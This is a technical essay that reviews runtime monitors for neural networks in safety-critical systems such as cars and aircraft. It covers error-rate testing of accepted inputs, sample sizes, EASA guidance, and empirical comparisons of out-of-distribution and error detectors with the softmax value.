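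Later defenders of evidential networks claim less for them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret the evidence as pseudo-counts in a generalized form of Bayes' rule. They call the resulting uncertainty "distributional" because the method uses one fixed set of weights and so ignores uncertainty about them. They accept that it doesn't vanish with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning as a heuristic that gives a useful proxy for uncertainty. Current software still includes the method, with settings that illustrate the critics' point. *probly* (2026), a library for uncertainty in machine learning, uses $K/S$ as the epistemic uncertainty and sets the weight of the penalty to 1 for one collection of photographs and 0.01 for another.

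### Belief values in a safety argument

Engineers have also used these calculi to express confidence in the argument that a whole system is safe, for example by using Dempster–Shafer theory to combine evidence from tests. Rueß and Burton warn that such methods, including Bayesian networks, can give implausible results. They see no justification for relying on the confidence values in safety engineering without strong evidence that the values are trustworthy.

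This can happen through double counting. Suppose five test reports each assign 0.5 to "the system is safe" and leave 0.5 undecided. Dempster's rule combines them into a belief of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, without checking whether the reports are independent. If all five come from drives on the same sunny road, they amount to little more than one report, and the belief should be close to 0.5.

Rueß and Burton describe a qualitative alternative, in which engineers list the reasons to doubt a safety claim and then remove each one or show that it is irrelevant. For the five reports, one such reason is that nobody tested the system in rain. Engineers can remove this doubt by testing in rain. A sixth report from the same road would raise the combined belief to 0.98 without removing it.

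## Fourth view: test a claim about the accepted inputs, not each decision

If engineers should distrust calculated belief values, a safety argument may be better off without them. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng and colleagues argue that a monitor only has to accept a set of inputs on which the network is wrong less often than a stated limit, such as once in 1,000 decisions, and reject the rest. It doesn't need to output a degree of belief. Because the claim is about the accepted inputs as a whole, engineers can test it by running the network and the monitor on labelled samples and counting the errors among the accepted ones.

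Cheng and colleagues start from what safety engineers call a doer-checker arrangement, in which one component does the work and another checks it. The checker has to be more reliable than the doer, but many monitors are themselves built with machine learning, so they need at least as much scrutiny as the network they check.

### Three sets and four requirements

The argument uses three sets of inputs: those the monitor accepts ($A$), those in the operational design domain, or ODD, meaning the conditions under which the system is specified to work ($D$), and those on which the network is certain ($C$). Cheng and colleagues state four requirements:

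1. Every input that the monitor accepts lies in the ODD, so $A \subseteq D$.
2. If the network is uncertain and reports "uncertain", its output counts as correct.
3. Where the network is certain, its error rate is below the limit ε.
4. The monitor rejects every input on which the network is uncertain, so $A \subseteq C$.

Requirements 2 and 3 together keep the network's error rate below the limit, because its outputs are either marked uncertain, which counts as correct, or marked certain and rarely wrong. Requirements 1 and 4 concern the monitor. If the ODD excludes snow, the monitor must not accept pictures of snowy roads, though it may reject some pictures of dry roads.

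An input can satisfy one of the monitor's requirements and violate the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples for a car that reads traffic signs on European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned the sign from the few training pictures that show it. The network may also miss a European sign because its developers chose training settings that gave the best average score. A monitor that only checks the ODD would accept both European signs.

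Cheng and colleagues require no relation between the ODD and the inputs on which the network is certain, so engineers can check the monitor's two requirements separately. They need to know the conditions in each picture, such as whether there is snow, to check that it is in the ODD, and they need to run the network to check that the network is certain.

A monitor that rejects everything meets both requirements, since the empty set is a subset of every set, so developers also need a lower limit on how much the monitor accepts. Also, a low average error rate over a set doesn't guarantee a low rate on a subset of it. Suppose the network is certain about 10,000 inputs and wrong on five of them, an error rate of 0.05%. A monitor that accepts 1,000 of these inputs, including all five errors, meets the requirement $A \subseteq C$, but the error rate among its accepted inputs is 0.5%.

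Cheng and colleagues also offer a shortcut that closes this second gap. They suggest it may be enough to show that the network's error rate is below ε on the inputs the monitor accepts at its chosen threshold. This resembles Guérin and colleagues' proposal that a monitor should detect the network's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, but adds a numerical limit.

### Why a small calibration error is not enough

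Researchers often try to improve the expected calibration error (ECE). Cheng and colleagues object that a good ECE does not directly provide a safety claim, and that pursuing a good ECE can easily lead to needless engineering.

Suppose a monitor accepts decisions with a confidence above 0.999. These make up 5% of all decisions, and their average confidence is 0.9995, but only 98% of them are correct. This gap of 0.0195 adds only about 0.001 to the ECE. If every other decision is perfectly calibrated, the total ECE is also about 0.001, which is excellent. Yet 2% of the accepted decisions are wrong, which is twenty times a limit of 0.1%.

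A network can also be badly calibrated on its accepted decisions even though they are safe to act on. If it gives each of them a confidence of 0.6 and gets them all right, its ECE on them is 0.4, which is very high. Recalibrating the network would lower its ECE, but the safety claim doesn't depend on ECE.

As a defender of calibration could point out, the first example is badly calibrated at high confidence, and the safety claim would follow if decisions with a confidence above 0.999 were correct at least 99.9% of the time. But to show that they are correct that often, developers would have to count the errors among decisions above the threshold, which is the test that Cheng and colleagues propose.

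### How many samples the test needs

Cheng and colleagues recommend statistical hypothesis testing without working out the numbers, but the basic calculation is short. If the network's error rate on accepted inputs is $p$ and the samples are independent, the probability of finding no errors in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude an error rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, developers need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

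For $p = 0.001$ this gives $n = 2{,}995$. If a network is wrong on at least 0.1% of accepted inputs, the chance that it makes no errors on 2,995 of them is at most 5%. For small error rates, $n$ is roughly $3/p$, so a limit ten times lower needs about ten times as many samples. Only accepted inputs count toward $n$, so if the monitor rejects a fifth of all inputs, developers need about 3,744 inputs to get 2,995 accepted ones.

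A single error changes the result considerably.

| Errors found | Accepted samples needed to exclude 0.1% | Rate excluded with only 2,995 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 0.21% |

With one error in 2,995 samples, the observed error rate is 0.03%, well below the limit, but the test still fails because a network with a true error rate of 0.1% would do at least this well about one time in five.

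Developers have to fix the test plan and the monitor's threshold before the test starts. If they find one error and then carry on to 4,742 samples so that they can apply the second row, a network with an error rate of 0.1% gets two chances to pass, and it will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If they try several thresholds on the same samples and keep one that passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

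Dependent samples are a bigger problem. Suppose developers collect 3,000 video frames without an error, but the frames show only 100 different signs, each for 30 frames. If the network gets either all frames of a sign right or all of them wrong, the developers effectively have 100 samples and can exclude only error rates above about 3%. To exclude error rates above 0.1%, they would need 2,995 signs, or about 90,000 frames. In practice, the frames of one sign are partly dependent, so the effective number of samples lies between 100 and 3,000, and counting signs instead of frames is the cautious choice.

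### Where the samples come from

The result holds only for the population the samples come from. Cheng and colleagues suggest using everything that a fleet of identically equipped cars records over a long period, such as a year. People could first drive the cars in all reasonable conditions, with the sensors used for driver assistance. The manufacturer could later upgrade the cars to automated driving with a narrower ODD.

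This approach also collects pictures from outside the ODD, which developers need for testing whether the monitor rejects such inputs, but there may be few of them. If the recordings include 30 independent snowy scenes and the monitor rejects them all, developers can conclude only that it accepts at most about 9.5% of snowy scenes.

Some limits of an ODD can't be seen in a picture. If the ODD is Munich, an ordinary monitor is unlikely to tell its streets from those of other German cities. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend describing the ODD by attributes such as the weather or features of pedestrians. A satellite receiver could check the location, but that would be a separate monitor.

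### Certainty at one point

To test whether the monitor rejects every input on which the network is uncertain, engineers first have to decide whether the network is certain at each sampled input. They don't need to find the exact boundary between certain and uncertain inputs. Cheng and colleagues use the test mentioned earlier, which counts the network as certain at a labelled input if its answer is correct and stable under small random changes to the input. They don't specify how large these changes should be or how many of the answers have to agree.

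The sample-size formula applies here too. If 100 altered copies all get the same answer, engineers can exclude a disagreement rate above about 3%.

Cheng and colleagues connect the idea to randomized smoothing, a defence against deliberately altered inputs that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses this class with probability $q$ above one half, the vote stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

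$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.25 and $q = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.58. The guarantee covers every change smaller than $R$, including the worst one. Agreement among random copies doesn't guarantee this by itself. But the guarantee applies to the vote's decision, so engineers who run the original network in the car and use the random copies only for testing don't get it.

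A network may classify a rare warning sign as a speed limit, just as the digit classifier labels a handbag an 8, and give the same answer on every altered copy of the image. Randomized smoothing would then certify that the wrong answer is stable.

Cheng and colleagues count the network as certain only where its answer is also correct, so by definition it is never wrong on a sampled input where it is certain. It therefore always meets the requirement that its error rate on those inputs be below ε. Everything then depends on the monitor, which must reject every input on which the network is wrong or unstable. If engineers drop the correctness check, a network can fail the requirement, and this one does wherever such signs are common enough.

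A monitor in operation has no labels, so it could check only the agreement and would accept the rare sign. The definition with the correctness check is reasonable for testing, but it is stricter than the safety claim. If the network answers correctly but its answer changes under slight noise, accepting the input counts against the monitor, though it adds nothing to the error rate.

### From a test result to a safety case

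A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the car stops at stop signs, and divides it into narrower claims until there is evidence for each. The test of accepted inputs would be the evidence for the narrower claim that the network misreads fewer than one in 1,000 of the signs the monitor accepts. Other evidence would have to show that the monitor rejects conditions outside the ODD, that the car responds safely to an alarm, and that the tested recordings resemble the roads where people will use the car.

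Cheng and colleagues want to use Dempster–Shafer theory to combine the statistical confidence of the individual tests, so they accept belief values in the safety argument while rejecting them as a requirement for monitors. Rueß and Burton's warning about such values therefore applies to their proposal, although here the values would at least come from counted errors.

A wrong decision doesn't always cause an accident, because later cameras, other sensors or the planning software may correct it. Rueß and Burton use Bayes' rule to connect the two. If a fault in the perception network is the only possible cause of failure, then

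$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{fault}) \times P(\text{fault})$$

Suppose the network is wrong on 0.1% of accepted decisions, and one in 1,000 of these errors leads to a failure. That is one failure in a million decisions, or an average of one every 28 hours of driving at ten decisions a second. Rueß and Burton give less than one hazardous event in 10⁹ as an example of a tolerable level. If the unit is hours, developers would need about three billion hours without such an event to confirm it directly, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars more than 300 years of driving day and night.

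The test is therefore useful for a component with a modest error limit, and the rest of the argument has to come from the design of the system. The test data also have to keep resembling operation after the sale. Hodge and colleagues want the system to keep checking its requirements while in use and to log violations, which can invalidate the safety case. They also want developers to specify a monitor by measurable rates rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector".

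### What aviation authorities ask of monitors

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets out the most detailed expectations in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. One of the paper's worked examples is a visual landing guidance system, whose task is close to the runway detection that Dario and colleagues studied.

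EASA asks applicants to design the system so that it can

- indicate its level of confidence in the network's output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty
- monitor whether the inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution
- monitor whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- monitor whether the confidence stays within a specified level
- record the results of all this monitoring.

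In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (2025), Torens and Gupta of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) interpret the guidance as requiring supervision of operating conditions, including a check that they match the training distribution.

EASA thus wants an ODD check much like the one Cheng and colleagues require, but it also wants the confidence number they consider unnecessary, so an applicant who followed only their approach would not meet the guidance. EASA doesn't define this number in the objective, so it could be a softmax value, a calibrated probability or an ensemble's spread.

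When inputs fall outside the ODD, EASA expects the rest of the system to take over and keep the operation safe. It notes that checking the limits may be simple for a few sensor readings but is much harder for images, for which it mentions OOD detectors as a possible technique. For now, it accepts only applications that keep machine learning out of the most critical items, which for aircraft systems are those at the two highest of the five assurance levels.

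The whole scheme depends on a clear ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), also from DLR, finds that defining the ODD is still a key difficulty for developers who use EASA's framework. One solution is to derive it from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a method for this, and the resulting ODD can also serve as a monitor during operation and as evidence for certification. However, if the same data define both the ODD and the monitor, checking that accepted inputs lie in the ODD shows little more than that they resemble those data, as in the first view.

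None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first general rules on trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period ended in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to the comments. It plans a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may be present only remotely or not at all.

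### An average and the decision at hand

Supporters of the other views can object that a claim about all accepted inputs says little about any one of them. Suppose a monitor accepts 20,000 independent test inputs and the network is wrong on eight. Developers can exclude an error rate above about 0.07%, so the network meets a limit of 0.1%. But if all eight errors come from 100 pictures taken in heavy rain at dusk, the error rate in those conditions is 8%, and the monitor doesn't warn the driver.

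In its guidance on estimating failure probabilities from test results, EASA warns that such errors are "quantities on average" and asks applicants to take this into account. It also suggests identifying regions of the ODD where errors are more common. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells to check how much data each one contains and whether the network is stable there.

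Testing the error rate in every cell would take a very large number of samples. Four conditions, such as brightness, rain, distance and speed, with five steps each, give 625 cells. At 2,995 error-free samples per cell, developers need about 1.9 million samples. With ten conditions they need about 29 billion. Even then, each cell covers many different scenes, and the errors may be concentrated in some of them.

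The objection also applies to calibrated probabilities, which are averages over decisions with the same confidence. If a monitor has ten confidence levels, developers have ten claims to test and must divide their samples among them. Cheng and colleagues use all the samples to test one claim. If the car can only drive on or brake, and every error is equally serious, testing one claim well seems to me the better use of scarce data. If the car can also slow down, or if some errors are far worse than others, a single limit is too crude. Developers can set a separate limit for stop signs, but to show an error rate below 0.1% for them, they need another 2,995 accepted stop signs without an error.

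## Do monitor signals predict wrong decisions?

A monitor is worth installing only if its alarms are related to the network's errors, whatever one takes the alarms to mean. Labelled test data can show whether the two are related. The 2018 paper on the pattern monitor reports most of the numbers needed to check this, but presents them as evidence about resemblance to the training data.

### The digit experiment as degrees of belief

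Cheng and colleagues ran the digit network and its monitor on validation pictures. They reported how often the monitor raised an alarm and what share of the alarms were for misread digits. The table converts their percentages into counts per 10,000 pictures, of which the network misread 119. γ is again the largest Hamming distance from a stored pattern that the monitor accepts.

| γ | Alarms | Errors among them | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Error rate after an alarm | Error rate after silence |
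|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% | 21.9% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% | 31.7% | 1.01% |

The alarms clearly help predict wrong decisions. At γ = 0, 82 of the 766 alarms were for misread digits, compared with about 9 expected among 766 pictures picked at random.

Based on the network's error rate alone, each decision has a 98.8% chance of being correct. At γ = 0, this chance falls to 89.3% if the monitor raises an alarm and rises to 99.6% if it doesn't. At γ = 2, it falls to 68.3% with an alarm but rises only to 99.0% without one. Even the alarm that most strongly indicates an error in this experiment therefore leaves the decision more likely right than wrong.

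By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of an error by the monitor's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate. At γ = 0 this factor is about 10, which turns odds of 1 to 83 into odds of 1 to 8.3. At γ = 2 the factor is about 38. The odds after an alarm also depend on the network's error rate, so they can change even when the factor stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues recommend raising γ until an alarm is reasonably likely to coincide with an error, which favours γ = 2. But the best setting depends on the losses. With the losses used earlier, 1 for an unnecessary stop and 99 for acting on a wrong decision, a machine should stop whenever the probability of an error exceeds 1%. Without a monitor it would stop every time, at an average loss of 0.99. With the monitor at γ = 0 it stops only after an alarm, and the average loss falls to 0.43. At γ = 1 the loss is 0.76. At γ = 2, where alarms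 are most reliable, the error rate without an alarm is still slightly above 1%, so the machine should stop every time and the monitor makes no difference.

The order reverses if acting on a wrong decision has a loss of only 4. Stopping then reduces the expected loss only if the probability of an error exceeds 20%. The machine should therefore ignore alarms at γ = 0 and stop for those at γ = 1 and γ = 2, and γ = 2 gives the lowest loss of the three.

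These probabilities are estimated from few errors. The 31.7% comes from 19 errors in 60 alarms, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 44%. In subjective logic, the uncertainty is 0.03 for the 60 alarms and 0.0002 for the 9,940 cases without an alarm.

### Why the stop-sign results stand apart

The paper's results for traffic signs look even better, with more than half of the alarms at γ = 3 raised on misread signs, but the monitor covered only the stop sign. The network's error rate of 3.27% is for all 43 classes, and the paper doesn't give the number of stop signs it misread. We therefore can't calculate what share of those errors the monitor caught, or how often the network was wrong when the monitor raised no alarm.

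It doesn't give the number of test images behind the percentages either, but all of them fit a set of 240.

| γ | Alarms | Errors among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

If 240 is right, raising γ from 0 to 3 for stop signs removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only 2 of the 8 errors that the monitor had caught. For digits, raising γ from 0 to 2 lost 63 of the 82 caught errors. A larger comfort zone thus lost few detections for stop signs but most of them for digits, though the stop-sign result rests on eight errors. The reported 54.5% is the share of stop-sign alarms at γ = 3 that were real errors, 6 out of 11, and its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 79%. Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on a network that picks out the car ahead on a motorway, but they give no figures for it.

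### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong decision

The 2018 paper counted alarms on wrong decisions. Many later papers count alarms on unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor can detect one well and the other badly. Guérin and colleagues therefore define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and call any other input out-of-model-scope (OMS). Whether an input is OMS depends on the particular network, while whether it is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the task and the training data.

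Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can fail to predict whether a network's decision is wrong. It would raise a false alarm on a brightened photograph of a cat if the network still recognised the cat, and it would not flag an ordinary photograph that the network misclassified.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters. They paired each of three collections of small pictures, two of photographs and one of house numbers, with nine sets of unfamiliar pictures. Three of the nine sets showed things that belonged to none of the network's classes, three contained brightened, blurred or coarsened pictures, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are pictures deliberately altered to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

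The researchers knew which pictures were unfamiliar, so they could simulate an OOD detector that always identifies them correctly. Even in the tests that should be easiest for it, where the unfamiliar pictures show things outside the network's classes and every decision about them is wrong, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It missed a larger share in tests with altered pictures and adversarial attacks.

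Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses the network's mistakes on familiar pictures. Suppose a test contains 10,000 familiar pictures, 700 of which the network misreads, and 10,000 pictures of unknown things, all of which it gets wrong. The detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93.5%. But few machines will meet as many unknown things as familiar ones. With 100 unknown things among the 10,000 familiar pictures, the detector catches only 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%. An OOD detector therefore helps less in more familiar surroundings.

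The researchers then compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios, first as OOD detectors and then as error detectors. Two monitors, the Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, used internal activations. The other four used the network's output scores, including the softmax value. The researchers tested statistically whether one monitor in each pair did consistently better than the other. The ranking depended on the task. The box monitor had the highest catch rate for errors but not for unfamiliar pictures. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before the network computes its scores, had a clearer advantage in detecting errors. A developer who chooses a monitor by its OOD results may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

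The comparison has weaknesses. A high catch rate may only mean that a monitor raises more alarms, and Guérin and colleagues describe the box monitor as the most conservative of the six. The other five need a threshold, and the researchers set it to the value that worked best on the test data, which isn't possible in operation. The evidence that the two rankings differ is sound, but it doesn't show which monitor to choose.

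The same study also tested leaving misread training pictures out of the monitor, as Henzinger and colleagues do. One of the networks had misread only 127 of its 50,000 training photographs. Excluding misread pictures raised the average catch rate of a simple box monitor slightly, from 75% to 77%, and the share of justified alarms stayed at about 68%.

### What distance and uncertainty measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the same body of work on different grounds. It accepts that detecting inputs from another distribution can be a sensible goal, but argues that the usual methods can't achieve it. Distances between activations show whether the network's internal state is unusual, and output scores show whether the network is uncertain between its classes, but neither shows whether the input comes from another distribution.

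Their clearest example is a network that learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and was then shown dogs. It had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs produced much the same activations as the cats. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random input it should flag a worse score than a random input it should accept. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 53.7%.

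This limit applies to error detection as well. If the network classifies a dog as a cat and its activations are those of an ordinary cat, no monitor can detect the error from them. To find out how common this problem is, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which gave it information no real monitor would have. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult collection of pictures.

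Real monitors did much worse than this classifier, mostly because they treat all directions in the activations alike. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

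Li and colleagues' criticism of uncertainty is weaker for error detection. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, show several objects but have only one official label. Networks are often undecided about these photographs, so an uncertainty monitor flags them. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the photographs are familiar. But if the aim is to find wrong decisions, flagging them may well be right, because a network that has to choose between "desk" and "keyboard" for a picture of both will often choose the label that counts as wrong.

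### Three monitors on a landing approach

The runway study by Dario and colleagues tests these ideas on a safety-critical task, with three monitors that watch for different problems.

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended landing path. For example, the aircraft has to be within three nautical miles of the runway, and it must not roll by more than ten degrees.
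- The input monitor is the one described earlier, which checks four properties of the picture, such as its brightness.
- The internal monitor is a box monitor that checks the scores from the network's last layer before the output. It uses boxes built from correct detections only.

The network learned from 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways. The researchers tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, some of them from outside the ODD. They counted a picture as hazardous if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, which happened in 20.2% of them. With all three monitors running, 10.5% of the pictures were both hazardous and accepted, but the monitors also needlessly rejected 31.1% of all pictures.

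Rejecting any pictures, even at random, lowers the share of hazards, so the monitors deserve only part of the credit for halving it. Together they rejected 40.8% of the pictures, which left 10.5% of all pictures hazardous. Rejecting the same number at random would have left 12.0%. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of all pictures.

The published results also allow a calculation for each monitor separately.

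| Monitor | Rejected pictures | Share of these that were hazardous | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 19.1% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 10.6% | 38% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 48% | 39% |

If a monitor rejected pictures at random, about 20% of the pictures it rejected would be hazardous. The ODD monitor and the input monitor did hardly any better. The internal monitor did better, catching about as many errors as the other two with less than half as many false alarms.

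The ODD monitor isn't meant to predict errors. An aircraft approaching at the wrong angle is outside the conditions the system was designed for, so rejecting the picture is correct even if the network happens to find the runway. But then the errors the monitor catches shouldn't count as evidence that its alarms predict errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since the errors they catch overlap little. The overlap is indeed small, but it would also be small if the alarms were placed at random.

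### When noise covers the picture

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same test pictures in five ways, each at three strengths. They left out the ODD monitor because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The strongest noise made the network wrong on 81.6% of the pictures. The input monitor caught all these errors, but only by rejecting every picture. It also rejected every picture in four of the other fourteen cases. Rejecting everything is an effective response to a broken camera, but a very simple test of image quality would give the same result.

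The input monitor didn't always detect the damage. Under medium-strength frosted blur, it flagged 16% of the hazardous pictures and 22% of the safe ones, so it was less likely to flag a picture that the network got wrong than one it got right. The four properties it checks apparently change little under this blur, although the network's error rate nearly doubled.

The internal monitor had a worse reversal under the strongest noise. It flagged 6% of the hazardous pictures and 46% of the safe ones, so an alarm was evidence that the network was right. This is probably because the monitor checks the activations belonging to each detected runway. If noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, there is no detection to check and the monitor raises no alarm. When the network finds the runway, noise may push the activations out of their boxes even though the position is correct.

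Dario and colleagues suggest placing the input monitor first, so that the internal monitor judges only the pictures that pass. This works for noise, where nothing passes. With frosted blur of medium strength, 38.6 of every hundred pictures are hazardous, and the two monitors together still let through 27.5 of those. They state that the system's availability with these monitors is too low for safety-critical use.

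### Internal signals against the softmax value

In the first runway experiment, only the internal monitor did clearly better than chance. But the study doesn't compare it with a monitor based on the confidence score that the detector already gives every detection. The 2018 digit experiment also lacks this comparison.

If we use the Hamming distance as a score and count ties as half, the table above gives an AUROC of about 82% for detecting misread digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel found about 97% for the softmax value on the same kind of digits. They used a different network, so the comparison is only rough, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap.

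Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison of monitor signals in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Separate research communities had developed methods for detecting errors, detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating uncertainty, and had tested them with separate procedures. Jaeger and colleagues tested how well about a dozen scores from these methods could find wrong decisions. Their data included tissue samples, wildlife photographs and house numbers, with several kinds of distribution shift.

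Researchers sorted the decisions by score, calculated the error rate among the accepted decisions at every possible threshold, and averaged the results. This average is low if the network makes few errors and the score puts those errors last. On familiar photographs in 100 classes, a large network averaged 1.4% with the softmax value and 2.1% with the Mahalanobis distance. On wildlife photographs, the averages were 8.6% and 18.8%. The Mahalanobis distance did better mainly on pictures from classes missing from the training data. For house-number digits that the researchers had left out of training, it averaged 12.4%, compared with 14.7% for softmax.

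Across the realistic range of failures, no method from the literature beat the softmax value. The comparison also gave little support to the idea that a monitor can separate ignorance from randomness. In one of the wildlife tests, using dropout, the epistemic part of the uncertainty had an average error of 21.8% and the aleatoric part 17.5%, although one would expect the epistemic part to do best on animals that the network had never seen.

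Later surveys don't contradict this. Schotschneider and colleagues rate monitors of internal activations above monitors of inputs or outputs for detecting errors on familiar data. But they based this rating on a summary of published methods, without testing them against each other, and their overview lists most internal monitors as targeting unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues observe that refined versions of the softmax score do well on unfamiliar inputs but seem to do less well on the network's actual errors. This is a reason to doubt the refinements and keep the plain softmax value as the standard to beat. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also reports that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform simple scores like this.

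Computers normally store softmax values in 32 bits, which isn't enough to distinguish 0.999999999 from 1. Many confident decisions therefore receive exactly the same value, and their order is lost. In one of the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, this happened to 82% of the decisions of a highly accurate network. Storing the values in 64 bits raised their AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9% for the same network and pictures. A new monitor with an AUROC of 90% would therefore look better than the softmax value stored in 32 bits, but worse than the same value stored in 64 bits.

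### A monitor with a weak opponent

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) describes a monitor that treats the activations at five depths of a network as signals, much like sound recordings. The monitor breaks these signals down into frequencies and adds measures of patterns at several scales and a few statistics. A small additional network, trained on examples of right and wrong decisions, uses all of this to predict whether a decision is wrong. The idea is that the frequencies change more abruptly from one layer to the next when a network makes a mistake.

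The monitored network classified 94% of a standard collection of colour photographs correctly. In detecting the network's errors, the monitor reached an average AUROC of 79.0%, while the softmax value reached 50.5%, which would make softmax useless for this purpose. The monitor's average comes from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with AUROCs of 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2%.

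The softmax result is hard to believe. Of the paper's six other standard methods, five, including an ensemble, have AUROCs between 50% and 56%, and the Mahalanobis distance reaches only 32.7%. On the same collection, Jaeger and colleagues found a softmax AUROC of 93.7% for a network that was also about 94% accurate. An error in the evaluation seems more likely than all these methods failing at once. Compared with Jaeger's 93.7%, the monitor was slightly better in one run, slightly worse in another and useless in the third.

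There are two more reasons for caution. The small network learns partly from errors in the validation set, and the paper also reports results on errors in that set, without describing a division between the errors used for training and those used for testing. The abrupt changes between layers are also a faint signal. They averaged 6.99 for wrong decisions and 6.86 for right ones, with a spread of about 1 in both groups. If both groups follow a bell curve, the reported effect size corresponds to an AUROC of only about 55%. In one run, leaving out the frequency analysis even raised the monitor's result from 90.9% to 95.8%, though Arunan J warns that the versions trained for different lengths of time.

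### The test that would decide it

Combining an internal signal with the softmax value helps only if the signal distinguishes right from wrong decisions that have the same softmax value. Comparing one against the other, even fairly, doesn't show whether it does.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 decisions with a softmax value of about 0.9, 100 of them wrong, and an internal monitor raises an alarm on 200. If 20 of those 200 are wrong, the error rate is 10% with or without an alarm, so the monitor adds no information to softmax for these decisions. It may still predict errors when evaluated alone, if its alarms are more common among decisions with a low softmax value. If 60 of the 200 are wrong, the error rate is 30% with an alarm and 5% without, so the monitor clearly adds information, even if its own AUROC is lower than that of softmax.

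A suitable experiment has four steps.

1. Developers freeze the network and collect labelled inputs that it did not train on.
2. On one part of these inputs, they fit two predictors of the network's errors. One uses only the output scores, and the other uses the same scores plus the internal signal.
3. They run both predictors on the remaining inputs and compare them, case by case, with a proper scoring rule and at the threshold an operator would use.
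4. They repeat the comparison with other training runs, other networks and other conditions.

Monitor signals have to be compared on the same network because any method that changes the network also changes which decisions are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method could improve its ranking figures by adding errors that are easy to detect, even though this makes the network less accurate.

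*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) ran a small version of this experiment in November. A network trained on the colour photographs misclassified 708 of 10,000 test pictures. The internal signal was the distance between a picture's activations and the average activations of its predicted class, a simpler measure than the Mahalanobis distance.

| Signals | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted decisions |
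|---|---|---|
| Softmax value | 92.3% | 8 |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 |
| Softmax value and entropy | 92.4% | 8 |
| Softmax value, entropy and distance | 88.1% | 34 |

Adding the distance made the ranking considerably worse. The 95% interval for the difference between the last two rows is 3.5 to 4.9 points. It accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test pictures, since there was only one training run.

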